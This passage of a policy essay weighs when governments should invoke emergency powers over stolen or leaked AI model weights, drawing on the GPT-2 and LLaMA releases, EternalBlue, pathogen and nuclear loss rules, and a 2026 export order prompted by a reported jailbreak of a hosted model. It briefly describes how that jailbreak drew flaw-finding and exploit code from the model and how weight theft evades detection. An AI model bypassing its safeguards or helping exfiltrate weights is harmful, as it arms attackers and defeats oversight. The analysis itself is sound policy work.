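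Sunstein also argues that a harm must be serious as well as permanent to justify precaution. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, and so is spending an afternoon on tennis instead of work, but neither is serious. American courts apply a similar test before granting a preliminary injunction, which restrains someone until the court can decide the case. The plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely, and that the harm is more than minor. The same standard would be reasonable for an emergency order.

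*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) uses a hypothetical pollution example to show that unrecoverable policy costs favour waiting, while lasting damage favours acting early. A government can adopt a policy that costs $2 billion now, or wait ten years to learn how harmful the pollution is. If it can never recover any of the cost, waiting is better by $87 million. If it can cancel the policy after ten years and recover 90% of the cost, acting now is better by $98 million. Acting now is also better, by $162 million, if the government can recover none of the cost but the pollution clears half as fast as in the original example.

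This supports a common reply to Sunstein's objection, that a government can let an order expire but can't do the same with copies of the weights. If most of the cost of a thirty-day suspension ends when the suspension does, the order resembles the policy that Pindyck's government can cancel. But an expiry date is not enough by itself, because in Pindyck's example acting early is better only if the government can recover about three quarters of the cost.

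An emergency order may do harm that continues after it expires. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) explains that companies are especially sensitive to risk when they cannot recover an investment, so a government that wants investment needs stable and credible policies. A company that has seen a rival's model suspended overnight may hesitate to build a data centre even after the suspension ends. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, writes that political inflexibility can also make policies hard to reverse, and that the irreversibility of policy often matters more than that of environmental damage.

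Pindyck's 2001 paper gives another reason for caution. The case for waiting becomes stronger when the possible outcomes become more extreme but their average stays the same. Only the good outcome affects the timing in this example, because waiting lets the government avoid paying for a policy that turns out to be unnecessary. After a theft of weights, the good outcome might be that the thief wanted only a commercial advantage. The more plausible this is, the more a government should hesitate before taking a step it cannot reverse.

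The reply to Sunstein is right about narrow measures, because the burdens of freezing a rented server for two weeks or ordering a cloud company to preserve its records mostly end when the order does. Sunstein's objection is stronger against a declaration that gives officials new powers over a whole industry, especially if legislators keep renewing it.

The reply is also less persuasive once the weights have spread. Because copies outlast orders, there is good reason to prevent copying. But existing copies will persist whether or not the government issues an order, so their permanence does not favour either choice. The case for an order then depends on whether it can prevent a further permanent change, such as a thief posting the weights publicly or an attack that kills people. An order that cannot prevent such a change imposes burdens and brings no benefits, however soon it expires.

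These costs can change which trigger is best. In the original example, if acting after spread and acting after harm each had a lasting cost of 5 on top of the 40, waiting for harm would become slightly better than acting after spread. If the government could instead halve the loss with warnings and targeted orders that cost only 10, acting after spread would have an expected cost of 12, against 18.8 for waiting. Acting after spread would then be the best rule for any catastrophe costing between 150 and 2,800, a much wider range than before.

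## What followed earlier leaks and losses of dangerous things?

In the comparison of triggers, the best rule depended largely on how likely a catastrophe is once weights have spread and how much of the damage early action prevents. Earlier leaks give some evidence on both, although the best-known AI cases involve models too weak to do much harm. Leaked hacking tools, missing pathogens and lost nuclear material have a longer and more serious history.

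### GPT-2 and LLaMA

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text in a fairly natural style. The company had trained four sizes but at first published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would misuse the larger ones. It released the 355-million-parameter model in May, the 774-million-parameter model in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report, explains that the intervals gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

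OpenAI released weaker versions first, which restored some of the gradual steps that developers usually skip when they publish weights. In August it wrote that it could still change its plan to publish the largest version in response to malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version or a finding by one of its research partners.

Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The largest model scored 6.91, against 6.72 for the version already public, so releasing it seemed to add little. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. But OpenAI reported in November 2019 that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, only some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, though it said it could not know of every threat.

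By then OpenAI was no longer the only one that could decide whether to release such a model. It had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, independent researcher Conor Leahy announced that he had copied the model and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI. Leahy changed his mind, but in August two other computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica of the full-size model. OpenAI's own final release therefore added little risk, whatever the model could do.

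People disagreed about whether the caution had been worthwhile. Oren Etzioni, who ran a research institute that had staged the release of its own model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, answered that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them.

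LLaMA leaked much faster. Meta announced the model on 24 February 2023, in sizes of up to 65 billion parameters, and let researchers apply for the weights case by case. On 3 March, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan to a copy on BitTorrent, where downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central website to shut down. The same day, a user proposed adding the link to the instructions on Meta's page for the model.

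Meta tried to have the copies removed. On 6 March it sent requests to Hugging Face, which took down the copies on its site. On 20 March it sent GitHub, a code-sharing site, a copyright notice about a script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere. GitHub removed the script the next day. Neither step affected the copies that people already had.

On 6 June 2023, three months after the leak, U.S. senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley sent Meta's chief executive nine questions and asked for answers within nine days. They asked how Meta had assessed the risk of a leak, how many researchers it had approved, and what it had done since to track misuse. They feared fraud, malware and harassment, but the misuse they cited was modest. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford University had taken down Alpaca, a chatbot built on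 LLaMA, after it gave false and troubling answers. The senators also conceded that open models can help researchers find and fix weaknesses.

VentureBeat reported that experts saw even a letter of questions as a threat to open-source AI at a time when Congress was considering regulation. Six weeks later Meta published the weights of a successor, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed many commercial uses.

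Nobody appears to have traced a serious crime to Meta's leaked model. This is some reassurance, but Meta could not monitor what people did with their copies. After Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, investigators would also have had trouble telling whether a suspicious text came from that model or the leaked one.

### What two mild outcomes can prove

GPT-2 and LLaMA did little damage mainly because they lacked dangerous capabilities, such as planning a network attack. Kimi K3, by contrast, has completed a simulated network attack. The earlier leaks show that many people will download an available model, and probably that some of them will try to misuse it, but they don't show what happens when the model can do what those people want.

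Two cases are also too few to estimate the risk, even ignoring the difference in ability. Two leaks would both turn out harmless 81% of the time if each had a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe, and about 90% of the time if each had a 5% chance. The two outcomes hardly help to tell 5% from 10%, but in the numerical example of the three triggers, waiting for harm was the better rule at 5% and acting after spread was better at 10%. Even twenty harmless leaks would favour 5% over 10% by only about three to one, and only if the leaked models had been roughly as dangerous as the one now missing.

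Within a week of LLaMA's restricted release, people were freely copying its weights, and removal requests could not reverse this. The GPT-2 case shows that rivals may soon reproduce what a developer withholds, so restricting one company may help only for a while.

Both cases also count against a loosely worded proliferation trigger. The word "dangerous" in the trigger has to rest on a firmer basis than the fears of the time. OpenAI in 2019 and the two senators in 2023 had thoughtful concerns about models that turned out not to matter much. If the law had let a government declare an emergency whenever it lost track of a model that a credible source considered dangerous, it could have declared one over LLaMA in March 2023. By July the developer was giving away a better model, and the government would have had to justify the emergency.

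### EternalBlue, a leak that did cause harm

EternalBlue was a program that the US National Security Agency (NSA) used to break into Windows computers. It exploited a flaw in the way Windows shares files over a network, and it could take over a machine without the user clicking on anything. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it along with other NSA tools, and began publishing some of the tools in August 2016. Former officials later told the *Washington Post* that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and had told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft.

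On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a software update that fixed the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. On 12 May, other attackers launched WannaCry, which used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypted their files and demanded payment. Within days it hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the hospital trusts in England. NotPetya followed on 27 June. It entered companies through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, then spread through their networks, partly by using EternalBlue. A US government estimate put the damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion, and the United States and Britain blamed the Russian military for the attack.

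A government that treated the April publication as an emergency would have had four weeks to get the existing patch onto machines before the first large attack.

An official request could have led Microsoft to release the patch free to Windows XP users in April, before WannaCry struck, but this would have made little difference. Microsoft no longer gave free updates for XP, an old version still common in hospitals and factories, and made an exception only after the attack. The security company Kaspersky found that about 98% of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which Microsoft had offered the patch in March, but their owners had not installed it.

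An order to install the patch might have done more. Britain's National Audit Office found that NHS Digital, the body responsible for the health service's computing, had told hospitals on 17 March and again on 28 April to install it. The health department had no formal way of checking whether they did. A government could have required hospitals and utilities to report back within a week, scanned their networks from outside, and told them to disconnect any machine they could not patch. Governments also had a sign that attackers were already using the leaked tools, because in late April researchers scanning the internet found DoublePulsar, a backdoor from the same leak, on tens of thousands of computers.

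We can only guess how much damage an order in April to install the patch would have prevented. It would probably have spared many of WannaCry's victims, although some hospital equipment runs software that only its manufacturer may change, and an update rushed onto thousands of machines can break some of them. The order might have done much less against NotPetya, which struck more than six weeks after WannaCry had made the flaw widely known and still found unpatched machines. NotPetya could also steal passwords from an unpatched machine and use them to enter patched ones, so a company with a few unpatched computers could lose nearly all of its machines.

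Still, this case supports acting on a leak before harm occurs, because defenders had a specific remedy and the orders needed to distribute it would have imposed little burden. Those orders would not have required power over the whole software industry. They resemble the warnings and targeted orders that made acting after spread the best rule over a wide range of stakes.

The most useful response to the loss came even earlier and needed no emergency powers. If the *Post*'s account is right, the NSA told Microsoft, the only company that could repair the flaw, before EternalBlue became public. If the NSA had waited until then, Microsoft would have started work on the patch in April and perhaps finished only after the attacks had begun. A developer that loses weights could do something similar by telling software makers at once which flaws its model can find.

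### Rules for missing pathogens and nuclear material

Governments have long required laboratories and nuclear companies to report a loss before anyone is hurt. In the United States, part 73 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers people who work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. Anyone who discovers a theft or loss must immediately tell the police and either the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or APHIS, a branch of the agriculture department. They must do so even if they have since found the material or know who took it. They must report by telephone or email what is missing, how much, from which room and when, then submit a full form within seven days.

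The laboratory must also immediately report any release, meaning that an agent has escaped containment or exposed a worker. The report must include how many people may have been exposed and what the laboratory has done in response.

US nuclear rules base the deadline for reporting a theft or loss on how dangerous the material is. *Reports of loss or theft or attempted theft or unauthorized production* gives a company licensed to hold one gram or more of plutonium or certain kinds of uranium one hour to tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about a theft or attempted theft. *Reporting of events* sets separate deadlines for shipments of strongly radioactive sources, and the NRC's *Reports of theft or loss of licensed material* sets them for smaller quantities.

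| What is missing | Who must hear of it | First deadline | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listed pathogen or toxin | CDC or APHIS, and police | Immediately | Form within 7 days |
| Plutonium or certain kinds of uranium | NRC | 1 hour | Not part of this rule |
| A shipment in the most dangerous category of radioactive sources | Police and NRC | 1 hour | Written report within 30 days |
| A shipment in the next category | NRC | 4 hours | Second call if still missing after 24 hours, written report within 30 days |
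| Other licensed material | NRC | Immediately or within 30 days, depending on quantity and the risk of exposure | Written report within 30 days of the call |

Some facilities under international inspection must report before they know of any loss. *Special reports*, another section of the nuclear rules, also covers unexpected changes to containment that make it possible to remove material without permission. An AI developer under a similar rule would have to report that its weights had been open to theft, even without evidence that anyone had copied them.

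A report of a theft or loss mainly leads to a search and an investigation. When a shipment in the most dangerous category goes missing, the company must investigate and keep the NRC informed. Its later written report must explain the circumstances, where the material probably went, how the company is trying to recover it and how it will prevent another loss. The pathogen programme passes every report of theft or loss to the FBI. Registered laboratories must have a written plan for such events and rehearse it every year.

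Most reports of lost or released pathogens prove harmless. The Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces the US pathogen rules, received no reports of theft in 2024 and nine of loss. One laboratory found its missing material after the FBI had learned of the loss, and the other eight cases were record-keeping errors, such as using up or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. The programme also received 273 reports of releases, after which 945 people received medical attention and none fell ill. It suspended no laboratory's registration that year. Between February 2003 and the end of 2006, laboratories filed 83 reports. The US departments of health and agriculture followed these up with the FBI and confirmed five releases but no theft or loss.

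A rule that declared an emergency at every loss would have produced nine emergencies in 2024, eight of them over faulty records. That rate would be acceptable if the rule required only a telephone call.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a worldwide count of incidents involving radioactive material, which 145 states report voluntarily. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) gives the total from 1993 to 2025 as 4,626. About 8% were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, 68% probably were not, and the intent was unclear in the other 24%. Both the first and last shares were lower in 2024, when the IAEA (2025) linked three of 147 incidents to likely trafficking or malicious use and could not determine the intent in 21. The other 123 mostly involved improper disposal, unauthorised shipments or material that turned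 up unexpectedly, for instance in scrap metal.

These percentages should not be applied to AI. Many of the nuclear incidents were not thefts, whereas anyone who copies weights out of a developer's secured system has presumably gone to some trouble and has a reason. Reporting may also partly explain the low rate of harm, since police who start looking within the hour are more likely to find a radioactive source before somebody opens it. An average is also a poor guide to the worst case, because one theft of enough plutonium for a bomb could matter more than all 4,626 incidents together.

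### How far the comparisons hold

Two days after WannaCry struck, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the loss of the NSA's tools to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The comparison conveys how serious the loss was but omits a difference that matters when deciding what should trigger an emergency declaration. A stolen missile is missing from the store, and the thief has only that one. The thieves of the NSA's tools took copies, as a thief of model weights would, so the originals stayed in place and the copies could be copied again.

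Like the missile, uranium can't be copied, so a thief who wants twice as much has to steal again. A company can check for theft by weighing its uranium and comparing the result with its records. Uranium also gives off radiation, which helps searchers. In January 2023 a capsule of radioactive caesium smaller than a coin fell from a truck somewhere along 1,400 kilometres of road in Western Australia. Searchers drove the route with detectors and found the capsule by the roadside on 1 February. No existing detector could find a copy of model weights on a hard drive in somebody's office.

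Stolen nuclear material is often not recovered. Dalton (2026), in *IAEA Says About 55% Of Nuclear And Radioactive Material Thefts Since 1993*, reported that the share of thefts during authorised transport had risen to nearly 70% in the past decade. According to Physics Today, the material stolen in more than half of the transport thefts has not been recovered. LLaMA's weights also leaked while Meta was sharing them with approved recipients, which suggests that sharing weights with partners deserves at least as much attention as break-ins at the developer. Lost nuclear material is still easier to contain than leaked weights because it can't be copied.

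Pathogens resemble model weights in that they can multiply. A laboratory must record the current quantity of each toxin it stores, but its inventory of living agents covers containers, locations, movements and use instead. This makes sense because a culture can grow back after somebody takes a drop from it. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001 contained spores grown from a flask at a US Army laboratory, although a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove this. Nobody had reported a theft. The absence of reported thefts in 2024 therefore doesn't rule out thefts that laboratories failed to notice, and any count of stolen weights would have the same limit.

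A larger difference is that officials decided long ago which pathogens and how much plutonium are dangerous. A laboratory manager who finds a vial of Ebola virus missing can report it without first having to show that the virus is dangerous. No list of model weights has comparable authority. Experts disagreed about how dangerous GPT-2 was in 2019 and disagree about much stronger models now, and a model's danger also depends on what is already public. An emergency order requires more certainty about the danger than a reporting duty does, so models need to be tested for danger before a loss if an order is to come quickly enough to help.

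The closest comparison is with EternalBlue, a stolen NSA exploit that, like model weights, was information. The NSA could not recall it, the thieves could publish it whenever they liked, and it was most dangerous before defenders caught up. Running a leading model takes expensive machines and some skill, whereas EternalBlue worked on almost any laptop, so fewer people could use stolen weights in the first month. But one patch closed the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, and no single patch can protect against a model that keeps finding new flaws.

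In these fields, loss alone is not treated as a reason for extraordinary powers over people who had nothing to do with it. Even after WannaCry disrupted hospitals across England, the British government did not use its emergency powers under the Civil Contingencies Act. The pathogen and nuclear rules put the burden on whoever held the missing material and on the police who look for it.

Regulators in older fields, such as pathogen research, have less need of emergency powers because their ordinary powers are strong. US health officials may inspect a registered laboratory without notice and copy its records. They may also suspend its registration if it breaks the rules in a way that endangers health or safety, even if nobody has fallen ill. A laboratory must accept these conditions to be allowed to keep the pathogen. If an AI developer needs no such permission, a government that discovers a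 theft of model weights may have to choose between requesting the developer's cooperation and invoking a power meant for wars or disasters.

The older rules are a strong precedent for requiring a report within hours, followed by a search and an investigation, even though most reported incidents will prove harmless. They are also a precedent for restricting the organisation that lost the material, if the law already gives a regulator that power. They offer little support for declaring an emergency. A government that wanted to declare one over missing weights would have to show that the particular model was dangerous and that emergency orders could still prevent harm, as an order to install Microsoft's patch could have done in April 2017.

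## Why not act sooner, on capability alone?

A government might do better to act while the developer still holds the only copies of a model's weights, because its best options are gone once someone else has them. The US government did this in June 2026, when it cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models without alleging that anyone had taken their weights. The order took effect within hours and ended within three weeks, but the government and the company never publicly agreed on whether the danger had justified it.

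### Prevention before release or training

The main argument for acting early is that a thief may copy the weights before anyone is watching. Barnett therefore thinks that as soon as a developer completes a catastrophically dangerous model, a government should at least monitor what the developer runs on its chips and watch for exfiltration.

Preventing a dangerous model from being trained would be easier than controlling it afterwards. A finished model needs only a few chips, so a government would have to monitor even small groups of them. Under the international agreement Barnett describes, states would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power and gather large groups of chips into monitored data centres. People could keep using existing models.

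Officials can measure computing power before training starts, when there is no model to test, but it is only a rough stand-in for danger. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so a limit that is right this year could be far too high next year.

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, and it works only under demanding assumptions. Officials must recognise the danger before anyone steals the weights, and do so accurately enough to avoid repeatedly shutting down harmless models. Their order must protect the weights as well as stop the public from using the model. It must also reach rivals with similar models, at home and abroad, or it will delay the danger only for the months those rivals need to catch up.

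Barnett gives reasons to doubt that officials can reliably recognise danger. Research on how AI could cause a catastrophe is at an early stage, and standard tests often miss important abilities, so officials cannot easily turn a test score into a level of risk. Barnett concludes that governments should act conservatively and not wait for clearer signals. This is sensible advice for measures that impose little burden, such as reporting rules and chip tracking. It is a weaker argument for an emergency order against one company, because officials who cannot tell dangerous models from harmless ones will sometimes stop a harmless one.

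### The June order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the public with filters that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a few partners for defensive security work. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a person close to the company as saying that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

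Two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, reportedly told senior officials that Amazon researchers had got the model to provide restricted information about cyberattacks. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes several calls between officials and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off American users too, because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

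On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of named organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days offline according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Access returned from 1 July.

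The closest claim to an allegation of proliferation came from an unnamed source. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Such a group could have used or distilled the model but would not have held its weights. Anthropic said that officials never raised this suspicion in their talks about the bypass and the export controls.

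### Conflicting reasons

In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He did not say what made this likely. A Bloomberg report in News Times (2026) notes that the letter contained no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary.

Anthropic attributed the order to the reported jailbreak (a bypass of the model's safeguards). In its statement that day, the company described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. This had turned up a few minor, known flaws. The company later ran the same tasks on other models, and Kimi K2.7, a predecessor of Kimi K3, found the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could also do this, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

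David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a much graver account. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports Sacks's claim that the technique gave access through the consumer model to Mythos's unrestricted abilities, which he compared to a cyberweapon. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government acted "reluctantly".

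The two sides also give different accounts of the timing. A senior official told Politico that the government had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not heard earlier about a threat to national security.

Lutnick's reason and Anthropic's are partly compatible. If the bypass unlocked the abilities of Mythos, a foreign intelligence service could have used them through a public website. The strength of that concern depends on how much the bypass unlocked. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding that it unlocked very little, but it did describe its tests. It also reported that the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had examined the safeguards from before and after the order and found both sets extraordinarily strong.

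Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the same testing centre, according to S&P Global (2026). If Anthropic reported the centre's view correctly, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards the government had considered inadequate.

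### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. BIS has used such letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

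Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers that Lutnick cited. One lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The other, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it.

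In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law requires for emerging technologies. Kessler said that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, which may answer only half of the question. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS does not need their sign-off for an "is informed" letter.

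A more basic doubt is whether anything was exported. Export law covers sending technology abroad and also "deemed exports", the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States. But a person who uses a hosted model never sees the weights. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and companies have relied on those opinions since. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

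The government has some arguments on its side. Rozenshtein thinks a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* predicts that officials will argue that access amounts to a release because users can distil the model. It disputes this argument because the rules on deemed exports already exempt the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the original code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, claiming that the department had exceeded its powers.

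The Harvard essay argues that an existing national emergency, declared over foreign threats to American information technology, would have been a weaker legal basis, because the declaration concerns imports and the statute behind it protects "informational materials".

Rozenshtein regards the weights as the part of a model that export law fits best, because they are the technology itself. Controlling only the weights would hardly have affected ordinary users, though it would have shut out foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have been needed to fix the problem. A Biden-era rule had put weights on the control list, but nobody enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The government had therefore used export law to stop people from using a model while giving up the rule written to stop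 the weights from going abroad.

### A decision without a standard

Rozenshtein calls the order a "standardless export letter". The four House members asked what criteria and level of evidence the department had applied, and whether it had tested other companies' models, including open-weight ones, the same way. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

An official told Axios that other models on the market did not exceed the level of Mythos, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. This is roughly a capability trigger, but a developer cannot apply it without knowing how officials measure the level of Mythos. It also does not fit the events of June very well, since what changed between the approval that Reuters' source described and the order was a report about safeguards.

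Safeguard failure is a poor threshold for declaring an emergency if any failure counts. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that no developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak. Anthropic concedes this about its own models and has warned that the standard behind the order would stop nearly every new release by any leading company.

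Without a standard, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a decision was based on security or a grudge. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. CyberScoop quotes Senator Warner asking whether "objective national security concerns" were behind the order. Sacks denied that the order was connected to that dispute.

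The government had a stronger case than the one it presented. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' offensive abilities give the finding of risk a factual basis. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), although hostile to the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic does not oppose capability triggers either; the dispute was over evidence and procedure. Days before the order, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky.

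Some of it could be settled in advance. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work the attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find it. The first measure is close to marginal risk, and the June bypass would score low on it if Anthropic's tests were sound. A regulator would want to do its own scoring, because the companies drafting the scale sell the models.

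### Easy to reverse and easy to repeat

The order does show how well a government can control a hosted model. While Fable 5 was offline, no outsider could use it for an attack, and Anthropic built a filter that, by the company's account, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often. The models were then restored, so if the order was a mistake, officials could mostly correct it in 18 days.

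The mistake would still have done harm. *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* (Bracy) describes an open letter in which nearly 80 security specialists complained that the government had taken the best models away from defenders. They wrote that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. A British member of parliament said that hospitals had been piloting the model when it became unavailable.

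Some effects may outlast the order. Politicians in France and Britain concluded that their countries should not depend on models that the US government can switch off. If their hospitals and companies move to open-weight models as a result, the order will have increased demand for models that cannot be switched off. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might become less open with the government. That would especially weaken a trigger based on capability, because officials learn most of what they know about a new model from its developer.

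Such orders could also become routine. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then waited until July for approval to release it widely. The Center for American Progress says the administration's framework covers models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Every new leading model would meet that description, whatever it could do. In the earlier comparison of triggers, the main weakness of acting on capability was that its drawbacks were certain, and the government would face them again with every release.

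That comparison also assumed that acting on capability prevents the weights from spreading, but the June order did little to prevent this. The weights stayed on Anthropic's servers, where an intruder could have copied them as easily on 13 June as on 11 June. Shutting out foreign employees may have slightly reduced the risk from insiders. An order meant to prevent proliferation would have addressed the company's security, for instance by limiting who could access the weights and requiring the company to monitor data leaving its network, and could have done so with little effect on customers.

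### What a proliferation trigger gains and loses

If somebody had stolen the weights of Mythos 5 in June, most of the argument about the jailbreak would have been irrelevant, because the filters would have stayed on Anthropic's servers. The government would have had to show that the copying happened, a past event that investigators can try to establish from records. It would also have been harder to accuse officials of inventing a reason to punish a company they disliked. Officials would rarely need a power triggered by theft, whereas one triggered by capability could apply every few months, as new leading models appear.

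The government would still have had to judge whether the model was "dangerous", though perhaps that would have been easier. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The specialists who signed the open letter would have disputed how much the theft added to what attackers already had, and a biological capability might have been even harder to assess. A government that waits for a theft no longer has to predict whether the weights will spread, but it still has to predict what people will do with them.

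If the government waits for a theft, it loses its most effective measure, because a letter like Lutnick's, sent the day after, would stop everyone except the thief. Theft is a more objective ground than capability, but only if somebody finds evidence of the copying, which a competent thief will try not to leave.

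## How would a government know that weights had been stolen or leaked?

Stealing weights leaves the developer's copy intact, so evidence has to come from records of who opened the file and how much data left the network, or from what the thief does later.

RAND (2024), in a study of how to secure model weights, expects the large size of the files to make theft easier to monitor or prevent. But developers also move weights for ordinary reasons, and each place that holds a copy needs its own records. Thiergart (2025), co-leader of an industry task force, said in the talk *Security* that some weights were still on researchers' laptops. A company may also keep records for only a few months, and a partner with a copy may keep none.

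A capable thief has good reason to stay quiet, since a developer that learned of the theft would start an investigation. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public. By the time a developer starts looking, it may have deleted the records that would have shown the copying.

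A public leak is much easier to notice than a secret theft, because whoever posts the file wants people to find it. The developer can quickly confirm the leak by comparing the file with its own, but by then other people have copies, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. A government is therefore most likely to learn of a loss when it can do least about it, and it may not learn of a theft while the thief keeps the only stolen copy.

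### Leaks on record, thefts unconfirmed

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. But RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, "and arguably two", had leaked irreversibly. RAND cited news reports about LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024.

The two statements are compatible because leaks and thefts are counted separately. LLaMA and the Mistral model leaked, and a leak is evident once the file appears online. A theft becomes public only if somebody detects it, establishes what the thief took and decides to disclose it. Developers and intelligence agencies may know of thefts that they have kept secret, and others may have gone unnoticed.

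No developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading model's complete weights since then. The closest case is the unauthorised access to incomplete weights at Fireworks AI in November 2026. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes two other breaches. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began. The group could use the model, but there is no public evidence that it obtained the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access.

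### How secure are the developers?

RAND defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each one should withstand. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and disloyal employees, level 4 most operations by capable states, and level 5 an operation that a leading state treats as a top priority. The 32 experts RAND interviewed to develop the levels largely agreed about what weaker attackers could do, but disagreed much more about what states could do.

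In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were just finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with a few possibly starting on level 4 and some well behind. This was an informal judgement from someone who campaigns for stronger security, and the companies had not published their levels.

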